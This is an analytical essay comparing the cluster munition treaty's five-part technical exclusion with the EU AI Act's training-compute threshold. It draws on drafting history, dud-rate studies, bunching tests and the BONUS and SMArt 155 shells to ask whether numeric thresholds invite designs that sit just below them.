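# Technical exclusions in the cluster munition ban, and whether AI thresholds invite designs that fall just below them

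## Thresholds in rules, and how to tell design from coincidence

Many laws and treaties use a number to define what they restrict. The Convention on Cluster Munitions, adopted in Dublin in 2008, bans weapons that open and release smaller explosive munitions. It exempts those that meet five technical conditions, including carrying fewer than ten of the smaller munitions. The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose AI models that took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations to train (a 1 followed by 25 zeros). With a number, makers and officials can usually agree on which products the rule covers, but a maker can also work out exactly how much to change a product to escape the rule.

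Some products fall just below each threshold. The US Army's new XM1208 artillery shell releases nine submunitions, as The Intercept reported in *Pentagon Inks Massive $200 Million Deal to Buy Controversial Cluster Weapons* (2026). Meta's video generator Movie Gen took slightly less than 10^25 operations to train, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps a database of AI models. Neither figure by itself shows that anyone had the rule in mind. The United States never joined the Convention, and a developer may choose the size of a model to suit its budget. Whether thresholds invite designs that fall just below them is a separate question from whether those designs do less harm, and the two questions require different evidence.

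### What cluster munitions do

A cluster munition is a bomb, rocket, missile or artillery shell that opens, typically in the air, and scatters smaller explosives, called submunitions, over a wide area. The Convention's legal definition is narrower. Riordan's introductory note for the United Nations, *Convention on Cluster Munitions*, uses an attack on an airfield to explain the weapon's military appeal. A large bomb leaves one crater in a runway, which a crew can fill quickly, while a cluster munition may leave hundreds, which take days to repair. But armed forces have mostly used cluster munitions to blanket ground where an enemy might be, rather than for such attacks, because they require less accuracy and fewer flights.

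Civilians suffer from this in two ways. The explosions cover an area rather than a single target, so anyone living there is at risk during the attack. Submunitions that fail to explode, known as duds, can still kill years later, much as landmines do. Many are shiny and brightly coloured, and children mistake them for toys. In 2025, clearance and survey work led to the destruction of more than 85,000 unexploded submunitions, according to the demining charity MAG (2026).

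During the negotiations, some states argued for a limit of, for example, one percent on the dud rate, the share of submunitions that fail to explode, instead of a ban. But manufacturers measure that rate in tests, while in combat, as Riordan notes, submunitions catch in foliage or land on soft soil and rooftops. The manufacturer of Israel's M85 submunition advertised a rate of "hazardous" duds below 0.1 percent. Researchers from Norwegian People's Aid studied M85 strikes from the 2006 war in Lebanon and found that about 10 percent of the submunitions had failed to explode, The Intercept reported. The two figures may not count quite the same thing, but the second is about 100 times the advertised maximum.

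Cluster munitions killed or injured at least 1,063 people in 2025, and 87 percent of those whose status was known were civilians, according to Human Rights Watch's *Cluster Munitions Ban Treaty Under Pressure* (2026). Humanity & Inclusion (2026) attributes 946 of these casualties to attacks and 117 to remnants. Fuzes that never failed would therefore have prevented only about one in nine of the 2025 casualties, but duds from that year's attacks will cause more in later years. Remnants account for three-quarters of the more than 24,800 casualties that monitors have documented since the 1960s.

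### Why legislators count training operations

Developers train an AI model by exposing it to large amounts of data and adjusting the numbers inside it, its parameters, as it goes. Training compute is the total number of operations this takes, and the usual unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation. *Thomson* (2026), a technical report on a family of language models, works out the total from the hardware:

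training compute = number of processors × seconds of running time × peak operations per second × share of the peak actually achieved

An Nvidia A100 processor running at its full rated speed for a week performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations (Heim and Koessler, *Training Compute Thresholds*, 2024). At that speed, a thousand of them would need about a year to reach 10^25 operations.

Legislators care about the harm a model might do, but nobody can measure that in advance. The argument for counting training operations instead is that more training compute lowers a model's loss, or prediction error, along fairly regular curves called scaling laws. Lower loss tends to bring greater capability, which raises the stakes if people misuse the model or it fails. Heim and Koessler concede that each of these steps holds only loosely, and they describe training compute as a "very crude proxy" for risk.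 They defend it mainly on practical grounds. A developer can estimate the figure before training starts, and a company that rents out the processors can check it without seeing the model. The figure also rises with cost, so a high threshold spares small firms. They would use it only as a first filter, then choose a model's safeguards based on closer tests of its capability.

The limit of ten submunitions is also a proxy, since the number in a shell is only a rough guide to the area they cover. Both rules limit something an inspector can count rather than the harm itself, so how well they work depends on whether a maker can lower the count without reducing the harm.

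### Four ways to end up below a line

Sometimes drafters write a rule to exempt a product that already exists. Riordan describes the Convention's exclusion as "unambiguously directed at" advanced weapons that find and destroy armoured vehicles. On that reading, negotiators wrote the conditions so that these weapons would pass, and the makers did not design the weapons in response to the rule. Critics of the result therefore have to dispute the negotiators' judgement about the weapons.

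In other cases, a maker changes a product to get below the threshold, and the change also makes the product less harmful. The rule has then reduced some harm even though it doesn't cover the product. Heim and Koessler expect compute thresholds to work this way. A developer who keeps the same algorithms but trains with fewer operations gets a less capable model, which they argue makes it less risky.

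A maker may also change the product without reducing the harm, which is what people usually mean when they say that a company has gamed a threshold. *Beyond Training* (2026) suggests that a capability that takes 10^26 training operations in a model that answers in a single pass might take only 10^24 in one that does more computing each time it answers. This is compatible with Heim and Koessler's argument, because they hold the algorithm fixed and *Beyond Training* does not. They also cite estimates that improvements made after the main training run can raise capability by as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would, while the fine-tuning involved usually adds only about one percent to the count. Their argument is therefore strongest for a developer with no other way to recover the capability lost by training with less compute.

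Finally, a product can fall below the line for unrelated reasons, such as a small budget or a narrow purpose. The larger of the two main models in *Thomson* took about 4.6 × 10^23 operations, less than a twentieth of the European threshold, so the law is unlikely to explain its size. But a product that is small for innocent reasons is not necessarily safe. ESM3, a model for designing proteins, took about 10^24 operations, and *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that the European Commission could still place it in the stricter category because of what it can do.

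To tell which of these cases a real product fits, an investigator needs to know what the maker would have built without the rule and how harmful each version is.

### The bunching test

Economists have a method for estimating what makers would have built without a threshold. It looks for bunching, which means more products or firms just on the favourable side of the threshold than one would expect without it. Kleven (2016) recounts in *Bunching* that the method began in research on taxation and has since spread to other fields.

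To illustrate the steps, suppose a law imposes duties on any product that scores 100 or more on some scale, and that 288 products are on sale.

| Score | Products found | Products expected | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59 | 48 | 48 | 0 |
| 60–69 | 44 | 44 | 0 |
| 70–79 | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| 80–89 | 36 | 36 | 0 |
| 90–99 | 62 | 32 | +30 |
| 100–109 | 8 | 28 | −20 |
| 110–119 | 14 | 24 | −10 |
| 120–129 | 20 | 20 | 0 |
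| 130–139 | 16 | 16 | 0 |

The investigator sorts the products into narrow bins and counts them, then sets aside the bins around the threshold, here those from 90 to 119, because the law may have distorted them. The investigator then fits a smooth curve to the remaining bins, in this case a straight line that falls by four products per bin. Extending the line across the gap gives the number of products to expect in each bin that was set aside. The line predicts 32 products just below the threshold, but there are 62, an excess of 30. Just above the threshold, there are 30 fewer products than predicted, which matches the excess, as it should if makers trimmed 30 products that would otherwise have scored between 100 and 119.

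About half of the 62 products owe their score to the law, but the test cannot identify which ones or show whether the trimmed products are any safer. It can also mislead. If the drafters had set the threshold just above a size that was already popular, the same heap would appear even though no maker had changed anything, so it helps to check whether the heap moves when the threshold does. *Dynamic Bunching Estimation with Panel Data* (Marx, 2018) found that standard versions of the test detected bunching too often in simulations with household incomes and overstated it in an application to charities.

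### Heavier cars in Japan

Ito and Sallee (2014), in *The Economics of Attribute-Based Regulation*, applied the test to a physical product. Japan sets fuel-economy targets that drop in steps as cars get heavier. Under the older standard the target fell from 13 to 10.5 kilometres per litre at a weight of 1,520 kg, so a manufacturer with a car a little lighter than that could win an easier target by adding weight. (The favourable side here is the upper one.)

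Their data covered every new vehicle on sale in Japan from 2001 to 2013, roughly 1,100 to 1,700 configurations a year. They counted the configurations in 10 kg bins and fitted a smooth curve that left out the bins at the thresholds. They then raised the curve over the lighter weights from which the extra cars at the thresholds must have come, to keep the total number of cars the same. They also assumed that no car had crossed more than one threshold, which makes their estimates of the added weight conservative.

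At 1,520 kg they found 285 more configurations than the curve predicted for 2001 to 2008, or 3.75 times the expected number. Across the whole market, about 10 percent of vehicles had gained weight because of the rule, by an average of 110 kg. In 2009 the government introduced a new standard with steps at different weights, and the excess configurations moved to the new steps. That is hard to explain unless manufacturers were responding to the rule. Officials also don't seem to have set the steps around popular cars, since almost all the steps were of regular width.

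Adding weight makes cars burn more fuel, which the policy existed to reduce, and makes them more dangerous to pedestrians and people in other vehicles. Ito and Sallee roughly estimate that the added weight would cause 103 extra deaths over the lifetime of each year's five million new cars. They credit the sliding targets with spreading the cost of improvement more evenly than a single flat target would have, since manufacturers had no market for trading compliance, but the added weight offset part of that benefit.

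### Why weapons and frontier models need other evidence

Ito and Sallee had thousands of observations, exact weights and thresholds that moved. The Convention's exclusion covers what Riordan calls a "narrow group of munitions", which is too few to fit a curve to. The harm is also hard to measure. A munitions analyst told The Intercept that there are no public data on how often the XM1208's submunitions fail in the field.

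AI models are more numerous, but still too few. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) put the number of public models above 10^25 operations at about 30 in April 2025 and forecast 103 to 306 by the end of 2028. More models would help only if their training compute were known, and many developers do not publish it. In those cases Epoch AI has to estimate it, often from a model's scores on standard tests. When it tried this method on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Qwen-2.5 72B, a Chinese language model, took 7.9 × 10^24 operations, but the method gave 1.5 × 10^25, wrongly placing it above the European threshold. Errors of that size would blur any heap of models just below the threshold. Epoch AI's list, which runs to about mid-2025, has 33 models above the threshold and another 22 that are probably below it but might not be. The distribution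 also keeps shifting, because the compute used to train notable models has grown about fourfold a year.

The remaining evidence is the history of each product: when the designers settled its features, what the rule said at the time, and what reasons the maker has given. Dates are most useful for ruling out a deliberate response to a threshold, since a design completed before anyone proposed the number cannot be a response to it. Makers' statements are weaker evidence. *Thomson* sets out its calculation and concludes that neither of its two main models falls into the stricter European category. This proves that the developers checked the threshold, but not that they would have built something larger without it. *Apertus* (2025), the report on an open Swiss model, gives 6.74 × 10^24 operations for the largest version. That is about two-thirds of the threshold, which is close enough to raise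 the question of design, but the figure alone is not enough to tell whether the developers chose the size to stay below it.

After international criticism of Israel's cluster attacks on Lebanon in 2006, the Israeli arms company IMI Systems promised a weapon that would do less harm to civilians. In 2017 the US military began testing the resulting shell, the M999, which carries nine submunitions. Elbit Systems then bought IMI and cancelled production after a backlash from investors in countries that had signed the Convention, but the US military later adopted the shell as the XM1208. The designers evidently had a reason to reduce harm, or to appear to, but nothing in this history ties the number nine to the treaty's limit of ten. The investors, at least, do not seem to have thought that nine submunitions put the shell outside the ban.

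## The five-part exclusion in the Convention on Cluster Munitions

The exclusion takes a munition outside the Convention only if it meets all five conditions. A shell like the XM1208, with nine submunitions, meets the condition on number, but it would also have to meet the other four, which cover the submunitions' weight, how they find their targets and two safety features. Negotiators settled the list in the second week of the Dublin conference in May 2008, while many delegations still wanted no such exclusion.

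### How the definition works

Article 2(2) of the Convention first defines a cluster munition broadly, as a conventional munition designed to disperse or release explosive submunitions that each weigh less than 20 kg. The definition includes the submunitions themselves, so a state cannot keep a stock of loose ones.

Article 2(3) defines an explosive submunition as a munition that is released by a cluster munition to perform its task and works by detonating a charge "prior to, on or after impact". The words "prior to" cover sensor-fuzed submunitions, which use their own sensors to search for a vehicle and fire at it from the air. Without those words, a maker could have argued that such a weapon was outside the treaty and needed no exclusion.

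Article 2(2) has three exclusions. Paragraph (a) covers munitions that release flares, smoke or chaff (material that confuses radar), and munitions designed "exclusively" for air defence. Paragraph (b) covers munitions that produce electrical or electronic effects. Paragraph (c) is the five-part exclusion. The air-defence exemption has no conditions on number, weight or duds. *Unacceptable Harm*, Borrie's (2009) history of the negotiations, attributes the exemption to Britain's "baffling insistence". Norway and the Red Cross suggested that air-defence weapons could qualify under paragraph (c) if they had the features it requires. The word "exclusively", which was not in the first draft, at least prevents the exemption from covering weapons that can also attack targets on the ground.

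The drafters also considered what manufacturers might build instead. During the war in South-East Asia, American aircraft carried dispensers, containers that stayed attached to the plane and released small bombs, or bomblets, directly. A B-52 bomber carrying two of the largest model could release more than 10,000 bomblets in one run. A dispenser is arguably not a munition, so the definition of a cluster munition might not have covered it. Jim Burke, an Irish army officer who led the talks on most of the other definitions, did not know whether any dispensers were still in service, but he feared that a ban that omitted them would make them attractive again. Article 1(2) therefore extends the ban to bomblets from dispensers. Britain pointed out that this might outlaw the rocket pods on its helicopters, so the drafters limited the term "bomblet" to munitions that do not propel themselves.

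### What each condition is for

The five-part exclusion applies to a munition that has five characteristics "in order to avoid indiscriminate area effects and the risks posed by unexploded submunitions". This opening purpose clause reflects the main legal complaint against cluster munitions, which, as Riordan explains, was about their indiscriminate effect much more than the suffering they cause to soldiers.

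| Condition | What it is meant to prevent |
|---|---|
| Fewer than ten explosive submunitions | Blanketing an area with explosions |
| Each weighs more than 4 kg | Making up for the limit on numbers with many small submunitions |
| Each is designed to detect and engage a single target object | Submunitions that explode wherever they happen to land |
| Each has an electronic self-destruction mechanism | Duds left behind when the main fuze fails |
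| Each has an electronic self-deactivating feature | Duds that stay live when self-destruction fails too |

The list follows the Red Cross's assessment fairly closely. According to the Dublin Diplomatic Conference's *Summary Record of Eleventh Session of the Committee of the Whole* (2008), the British delegation reminded the conference on 26 May that the Red Cross's president had named the main problems as inaccuracy, unreliability and use in massive numbers.

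In artillery shells, the minimum weight per submunition is likely to restrict numbers well before the requirement that there be fewer than ten. The Israeli M85 submunition weighs 292 g, and the 49 in an artillery shell weigh about 14 kg in total. Within that weight, a shell could carry at most three submunitions of more than 4 kg each, and nine would weigh over 36 kg. The limit on number matters more for large bombs and missiles, which could carry dozens of 4 kg submunitions.

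A self-destruction mechanism is a back-up, separate from the main fuze, that destroys the submunition automatically. Self-deactivation means that an essential component, such as a battery, runs out permanently and leaves the submunition inoperable. Norway (2008) proposed defining both features by their results, so that self-destruction would leave "no unexploded objects behind" and a deactivated submunition would be safe to handle. The final text describes the mechanisms and does not mention safe handling. It requires both features but sets no maximum dud rate and no minimum reliability for either feature.

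### Why self-destruction alone was not enough

Before the Dublin conference, several governments wanted to exempt any cluster munition whose submunitions had a self-destruct device, and others wanted to combine this with the one percent limit on duds. Their best example was the M85, which Israel Military Industries had developed to fix the high dud rates of older American submunitions. Experts widely regarded it as the most reliable submunition of its kind.

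The 10 percent dud rate for Lebanon comes from King, Dullum and Østern's *M85* (2007), which also looked at the weapon's earlier use in Iraq. British forces fired 102,802 M85s in southern Iraq in 2003. Their commanders assumed a dud rate of 0.74 percent, which would have left about 760 duds. A Norwegian bomb-disposal expert who worked in the area afterwards remembered two to four duds per shell, or 4 to 8 percent, which would mean several thousand duds. This estimate is one person's recollection, and nobody kept systematic records.

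The evidence from Lebanon in 2006 is better. The researchers confirmed that Israel had used M85s at 19 sites and studied six of them in detail. A trained team searched four of the six on and below the surface. Three sites gave firm dud rates of at least 9.6, 11.5 and 12.2 percent. The researchers could not calculate a rate at the other three but judged it to be well above one percent. One site had at least 20 duds in a square 50 metres across. At a dud rate of one percent, about 40 shells would have had to hit that spot, and there was no sign on the ground of such a heavy strike.

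Clearance teams knew about these sites because someone had found duds there, so the sample would miss any strike that left none. King and colleagues did not try to estimate an average for the whole war. A demining charity's quick check of another site suggested a dud rate of only 1.5 to 3 percent, although the charity expected a full search to find more. On the other hand, the researchers left out duds from shells that had failed to open properly, including 43 at one site. Conditions in Lebanon also favoured the weapon, with well-kept ammunition, professional gun crews and mostly hard ground. The true average may have been below 10 percent, but three sites at or near that level are very hard to reconcile with a claimed rate below 1 percent.

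The Norwegian government paid for the research, and one of the researchers worked for Norwegian People's Aid, which was campaigning on the issue. But Norway also had a stake in the M85 being reliable, because it owned some. According to an annex to *M85*, Norway held 53,000 cluster shells of two types, one of which carried M85s, and the two types together made up 40 percent of its artillery ammunition.

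The study also explains why the self-destruct device so often failed. If the main fuze and the self-destruct device each failed 10 percent of the time, independently of each other, only one submunition in a hundred would remain as a dud. But in the M85, a single accident could disable both. The submunition relies on the spin of the shell to arm itself. Some had their fuzes crushed as they left the shell, while others collided in the air or lost the ribbon that should have unfurled behind them. A submunition that had not armed could neither explode on impact nor destroy itself. Tests tended to miss the problem because they took place on hard ground, where the main fuze usually works and the self-destruct device is seldom needed.

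This meant that a treaty limit on dud rates would be almost impossible to check. Even munitions that met the limit would leave many duds after heavy use. Israel is thought to have fired roughly four million submunitions into southern Lebanon, and a dud rate of one percent would have left 40,000 duds. King and colleagues found that the M85 failed much less often than the older American types, but they could not tell how much of the difference came from self-destruction and how much from better design and manufacture.

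The M85 study covered small submunitions that fall freely, and expressly set aside weapons with a few large submunitions that seek their own targets and also self-destruct. Its evidence is a strong reason not to accept self-destruction alone as sufficient, but it does not measure how well the five conditions work together.

### Drafting the exclusion in Dublin

The Oslo process, the negotiations that led to Dublin, began in February 2007 with a promise to ban cluster munitions that "cause unacceptable harm to civilians". This wording left open whether some cluster munitions did not cause such harm. Borrie, who observed the talks, describes two loose camps. The "Like-minded" were 15 or so governments, many of them allies of the United States, and several had cluster munitions they hoped to keep. The far more numerous "Tee-total" states, mostly developing countries, opposed any exclusion for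 weapons with explosive submunitions. Eight states, including Costa Rica, Lebanon and Mexico, formally proposed deleting paragraph (c). Fifteen others proposed their own amendments to Article 2, alone or jointly, according to the list of papers on the Convention on Cluster Munitions' *Dublin Diplomatic Conference* page.

Don MacKay, a New Zealand ambassador, led the search for a definition. Delegations had suggested exempting weapons on grounds such as a small number of submunitions, self-destruction, sensors, or direct fire at a target. Many participants suspected that most of these proposals were meant to protect weapons already in stock. MacKay questioned the sponsors about the harm each exemption would allow, and often sought a technical opinion from Colin King, the former bomb-disposal officer who had co-written the M85 study.

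By 22 May MacKay had a draft that combined four conditions. A munition had to contain fewer than ten submunitions, and each had to be able to find and attack a "point target within a pre-defined area", destroy itself electronically and deactivate itself electronically. The draft had no upper or lower weight limit.

The idea of using weight came from Ove Dullum, a Norwegian defence scientist who also co-wrote the M85 study and thought it would simplify the definition and close loopholes. Dullum mentioned it at a conference in Wellington in February 2008, where French military advisers saw that it might exempt APACHE, a French cruise missile that releases submunitions to destroy runways. The definition then taking shape would have banned the missile. French and Norwegian officials began to talk privately. Both governments also wanted to keep sensor-fuzed weapons such as BONUS, a French-Swedish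 artillery shell, out of the ban.

On 21 May Norway proposed three weight bands for submunitions. The treaty would ban those under 5 kg. Those between 5 and 20 kg would be legal only if they attacked single targets and had both safety features, and those over 20 kg would fall outside the treaty. MacKay left the weight limits out of the draft because some delegations seemed confused about their purpose, although none had openly opposed them. This alarmed the French. Norway circulated an explanatory note on 26 May, and both limits went into the final text, with the lower one reduced to 4 kg. Australia had argued for 3 kg. Borrie writes that a 3 kg limit would have allowed an American bomb, the Sensor Fuzed Weapon, but also that the bomb has too many submunitions to qualify. If so, lowering the weight limit would not have been enough to allow it.

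France thus wanted the 20 kg limit to keep an existing product, APACHE, out of the ban. The limit is also easier for APACHE to meet than the five-part exclusion, because a weapon with submunitions of 20 kg or more needs no sensors or self-destruction mechanism and may carry any number of submunitions. The best defence of the rule is probably that submunitions this heavy are impractical to scatter by the hundred. But the rule does not address duds, and a manufacturer could use the same gap for a new weapon.

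Far fewer weapons in existing stocks met the five conditions. Borrie reckons that the conditions outlawed practically every weapon with submunitions in service with the participating states, including the M85 and several others with self-destruct devices. Britain, which had fought to keep the M85, announced on 28 May that it was withdrawing all its cluster munitions. The main weapons that remained legal were BONUS and a German shell, SMArt 155, each with two sensor-fuzed submunitions.

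### The objections of 26 May

When all the delegations discussed MacKay's draft on 26 May, Spain called the limit on the number of submunitions "an arbitrary figure". It also objected that the text favoured one technology over others, and wanted to judge a weapon by its effects within a defined area. Spain had a point about the limit, since nobody in the debate explained why nine submunitions should be acceptable and ten not. But it also had an interest in changing the draft, which would ban the Spanish MAT-120. That weapon had electronic safety features but not the rest of the list, and Spain later led an unsuccessful attempt to exempt submunitions with electronic fuzes.

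Finland doubted that the treaty should include numbers and weights at all, because they did not allow for future technology, and Benin warned against criteria that would become obsolete. Slovakia questioned why the safety features had to be electronic. If these states were right, the treaty might one day ban a weapon that did little harm. Jamaica worried instead that the exclusion would be a loophole for more advanced cluster munitions, and it was "not at all convinced" that any cluster munition caused acceptable harm. A fixed number carries both risks, and loosening it to avoid banning weapons that do little harm makes it more likely that harmful ones will be allowed.

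Austria objected that the drafters were setting abstract criteria without knowing what future weapons would do. It wanted language based on effects, together with a duty to report on new weapons and their effects. Venezuela similarly argued that nobody had shown that a munition meeting every condition could not still be indiscriminate.

The Red Cross supported Norway's minimum weight because, without one, states might make up for the limit on numbers "by other means". If the treaty had limited only the number of submunitions per shell, an army could have replaced each shell of 49 small submunitions with six shells of nine, scattering 54 instead of 49. A minimum of 4 kg makes each submunition almost 14 times as heavy as an M85, so the army would need far more shells to get the same number onto the ground. The Red Cross said the minimum would "future-proof" the Convention. That seems right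 for attempts to divide the same load among more shells. But a minimum weight does not prevent a heavy submunition's sensors from choosing the wrong target, and the Red Cross suggested that states should review the accuracy of exempted weapons and report on it.

### Who had to prove what

The order of the definition mattered as well as its content. It begins by banning everything that releases explosive submunitions under 20 kg, so anyone who wanted to keep a particular weapon had to argue for an exclusion. If the drafters had started from a list of banned types, critics would have had to show that each one caused unacceptable harm. Borrie's chapter on the months after the first Oslo conference is subtitled "Shifting the burden of proof". In a later thesis, *Understanding international efforts to address the humanitarian impacts of cluster munitions, 2003-08*, Borrie (2012) calls the approach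 "define-and-ban" and credits it with helping states to agree.

The M85 shows the effect of placing the burden of proof on a weapon's defenders. They had to show that it was safe enough, but evidence from the Lebanese sites contradicted their test results. If critics had instead had to prove that it was not safe enough, the defenders could have kept objecting that three sites do not establish an average.

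The burden of proof was less one-sided for sensor-fuzed weapons. Shortly before the conference, MacKay told Borrie that he would press both camps and ask states that wanted no exclusion: "Can you point to problems that have arisen from this weapon?" On 28 May the conference president, Dáithí O'Ceallaigh, told delegates that the definition covered every cluster munition ever used in armed conflict, according to the Dublin Diplomatic Conference's *Summary Record of Sixteenth Session of the Committee of the Whole* (2008). If so, the weapons it exempted had no combat record, and those states could hardly have pointed to any problems. Laos and the Democratic Republic of Congo had asked for proof that exempted weapons would not cause unacceptable harm, but the exclusion went ahead based on the weapons' design.

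### Whether the purpose clause adds a sixth condition

The Cluster Munition Coalition, an alliance of campaign groups that attended as an observer, had come to Dublin with the slogan "NO exceptions". Some of its members were angry when they learned that its negotiators welcomed the emerging text. The negotiators argued that the purpose clause tied the technical conditions to the weapon's effects, so a munition could meet every condition and still be illegal if it had the effects the clause describes. On 28 May the Coalition told the conference that the exclusion applied to munitions that "do not have the same effects as cluster munitions".

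There is a respectable legal case that the purpose stated before the five conditions bears on how the exclusion applies. The usual rules of interpretation require reading a treaty's words in context and in light of its purpose, and Iceland reminded delegates on 28 May that the law of treaties would guide how states applied the Convention. Lawyers also prefer a reading that gives every phrase some effect. If the five conditions alone decide whether a weapon is excluded, it is not obvious why the drafters included the purpose.

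But the wording makes the argument harder to make. MacKay's draft of 22 May referred to characteristics "which minimise its area effect" and the risk of contamination, which could be read as requiring results. In the final version, the munition has its characteristics "in order to avoid" those dangers, which describes an aim. A designer may fit a battery that runs down in order to avoid dangerous duds, and the weapon may still leave them. The clause also doesn't specify how much area effect is too much.

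The debate of 26 May offers some support for a literal reading. Germany was uneasy about mentioning area effects because it thought the exclusion should separate weapons aimed at areas from weapons aimed at points. Britain wanted precise criteria so that each government would not decide which systems were legal, and an open-ended test of effects would again leave that decision to each government. Delegates heard the broader reading in the Coalition's statement before they adopted the text. But the Coalition, as an observer, could not propose or vote on amendments, and its statement does not prove that any government agreed.

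Norway has since insisted on a literal reading of the definition, though in a different dispute. In 2012 representatives of the arms industry appeared to be arguing that one weapon should not count as a cluster munition because it left very few duds. Norway rejected this in its *Norwegian statement on compliance* (2012), saying that the conditions were cumulative, that the negotiators had considered dud rates and decided against using them, and that there was "no ambiguity in this wording". A government with a weapon that met all five conditions could borrow that argument and say that if good results in the field cannot exempt a weapon that fails the conditions, bad results should not ban one that meets them. The Coalition could answer that the purpose clause adds a requirement to the five conditions, so a weapon would need both the features and the results to be excluded from the ban. Norway's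 statement is compatible with either view.

Suppose a missile carries nine submunitions of 4.1 kg, each with the two safety features and a crude heat sensor that locks on to any warm engine. It meets the list on paper, but over a busy road it would attack buses as readily as tanks. On the literal reading, the missile is legal under the Convention, although the general laws of war would still restrict its use. On the Coalition's reading, it is banned because of what it does. A narrower reading excludes a munition from the ban only if its maker chose the features to reduce the harm. A munition with a token sensor added merely to pass would then be banned, which would address the conduct that worries critics of thresholds, but someone would have to prove the maker's motive.

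The purpose clause is probably most useful for interpreting the individual conditions. It gives a reason to say that the crude heat sensor does not "engage a single target object", or that a self-destruct device which usually fails is not a self-destruction mechanism in the treaty's sense. This requires no sixth condition, and a government that reads the list strictly could accept it. The clause would not help against a weapon whose features all work as intended but which still harms civilians over a wide area. For that case, several states were counting on later revision. Austria and Jamaica accepted the final text while noting that states could revisit the definition, and Canada had pointed out that a two-thirds majority could amend the Convention. An amendment would take longer than an appeal to the purpose clause, but it would leave less room for argument.

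## BONUS and SMArt 155, the shells the exclusion lets through

BONUS and SMArt 155 are 155 mm artillery shells that ordinary guns can fire. Each carries two submunitions that search for armoured vehicles on their own. BAE Systems in Sweden and Nexter, a French company now part of the KNDS group, make BONUS. GIWS, a joint venture of the German companies Diehl and Rheinmetall, makes SMArt 155.

### From the gun to the target

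The crew sets a time fuze before loading, and the shell flies like any other. Over the target area, a charge pushes out the two submunitions and their batteries switch on. According to EDR Magazine's *SMArt is back!*, the SMArt shell is by then falling at about 300 metres per second and spinning 200 times a second, much too fast for sensors to search the ground. A ballute, a cross between a balloon and a parachute, slows each submunition and cuts its spin to three turns a second. The submunition then descends under a parachute, tilted 30 degrees from the vertical, so that its sensors sweep the ground in circles as it turns.

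The search starts about 150 metres up, according to *Quo Vadis after Cluster Munitions* (Wich, 2008), a presentation by a Diehl manager. The sensor traces a ring on the ground with each turn, and the rings shrink as the submunition descends. BONUS has small wings instead of a parachute and comes down faster. *155mm BONUS* (BAE Systems, 2017) gives a descent of 45 metres per second, a spin of 15 turns a second and a sensor angle of 30 degrees. BONUS therefore falls 3 metres with every turn, and each ring lies roughly 1.7 metres inside the last, so a tank could hardly fit between them. The search covers a circle 200 metres across in less than four seconds.

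The sensors compare what they detect with stored descriptions of targets. BONUS measures heat in several infrared bands, and its second version, the Mk II, also measures an object's shape with a laser. *Munitions Employing Sensor-fuzed Submunitions* (Jenzen-Jones, 2021) explains that the Mk II rejects anything too high, too low or too wide, or with the wrong heat signature. SMArt combines an infrared sensor with a radar and a radiometer, which picks up natural radiation reflected from the ground.

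If an object matches, the submunition detonates an explosive behind a dish of tantalum, a dense metal. The blast folds the dish into a slug that flies at about 2 kilometres per second and strikes the vehicle's roof, where the armour is usually thinnest. SMArt fires the first time its sensors pass over a target, without human confirmation.

A BONUS submunition that finds no target destroys itself after a set time or when it hits the ground. SMArt's warhead fires once it is less than 20 metres above the ground, whether or not it has found a target, according to Rheinmetall's *SMArt155 sensor-fused artillery ammunition assures high-accuracy engagement of land and coastal targets* (2018). If that fails and the submunition lands intact, the warhead detonates when the battery voltage drops below a certain level.

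### Checking the shells against the five conditions

Jenzen-Jones, who directs the consultancy Armament Research Services, assessed both shells against the text of the Convention and concluded that neither is legally a cluster munition.

| Condition | BONUS Mk II | SMArt 155 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than ten submunitions | 2 | 2 | BAE Systems; Rheinmetall |
| Each weighs more than 4 kg | 6.5 kg | 6–7 kg | Jenzen-Jones |
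| Each detects and engages a single target | Infrared and laser | Infrared, radar and radiometer | Jenzen-Jones |
| Electronic self-destruction | After a set time, and on impact | Below 20 m, using the radar to measure height | Jenzen-Jones; EDR Magazine |
| Electronic self-deactivation | Present, mechanism not described | Battery runs down | Jenzen-Jones |

(Jenzen-Jones's table of specifications gives 36–37 kg for a SMArt submunition. That must be a misprint, because two of them would outweigh the 47 kg shell.)

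Both shells meet the numerical limits by a wide margin. Each carries two submunitions, where the treaty allows up to nine, and each submunition weighs at least 50% more than the minimum.

Of the exclusion's requirements, SMArt least clearly meets self-deactivation, which should leave a dud inoperable. Rheinmetall says that falling battery voltage triggers detonation, which makes it a second self-destruction mechanism, while Jenzen-Jones counts the same battery as the deactivating feature. Both may be right, because if the detonation also fails, the battery presumably goes on draining until it can no longer fire the warhead. Until then, a live submunition lies on the ground and may explode without warning, and Rheinmetall does not say how long that takes.

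### Which came first

Both designs are much older than the treaty. Bofors began a feasibility study for BONUS in 1982, according to METIS's *155 BONUS*, and Diehl BGT Defence's *GMLRS-SMArt* (2007) dates that company's work on sensor-fuzed munitions to the same year. SMArt entered development in 1989 and has been in service with the German army since 2000, according to DefenceTalk's *SMArt munition for British and Australian armed forces*. The Swedish and French armies received their first BONUS shells in the early 2000s. The Oslo process began in 2007, so neither design can be a response to the five conditions.

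It is much more plausible that the existing shells influenced the conditions. France and Norway wanted to keep BONUS and pressed for the weight limits. Even the number ten, which nobody justified in the debate of 26 May, may have come from a description of existing weapons. Before the treaty, Australia's Defence Department told a Senate inquiry that advanced types carried "usually less than ten" submunitions and sometimes only two. It added that these submunitions found their own targets, and destroyed or neutralised themselves if they found none. Its answers, in the Parliament of Australia's *Appendix 2* (2004–07), include most of the treaty's eventual conditions, but not the minimum weight. There is no evidence that the drafters borrowed from these answers, but at least one government was already using ten to separate advanced weapons from older ones.

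Governments gave up far more weapons than the exclusion let them keep, which suggests they weren't simply protecting weapons they liked. When the Convention took effect, Germany held 238,046 cluster munitions with more than 39 million submunitions, according to its declaration on the Convention on Cluster Munitions site. About half were 155 mm shells of a single type, with 63 bomblets each. Germany ordered only about 9,000 SMArt shells, according to *SMArt 155*, an online encyclopedia article. France withdrew its own 63-bomblet shell, the Ogre, when it signed.

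The limit is also looser than the two shells required, since a maximum of two submunitions would have protected both. The extra room admits other weapons. Jenzen-Jones notes that a Russian rocket with five sensor-fuzed submunitions would escape the ban, while a Russian bomb with 15 of the same type would not. (This assumes that the submunitions have a self-deactivating feature, which he could not confirm.)

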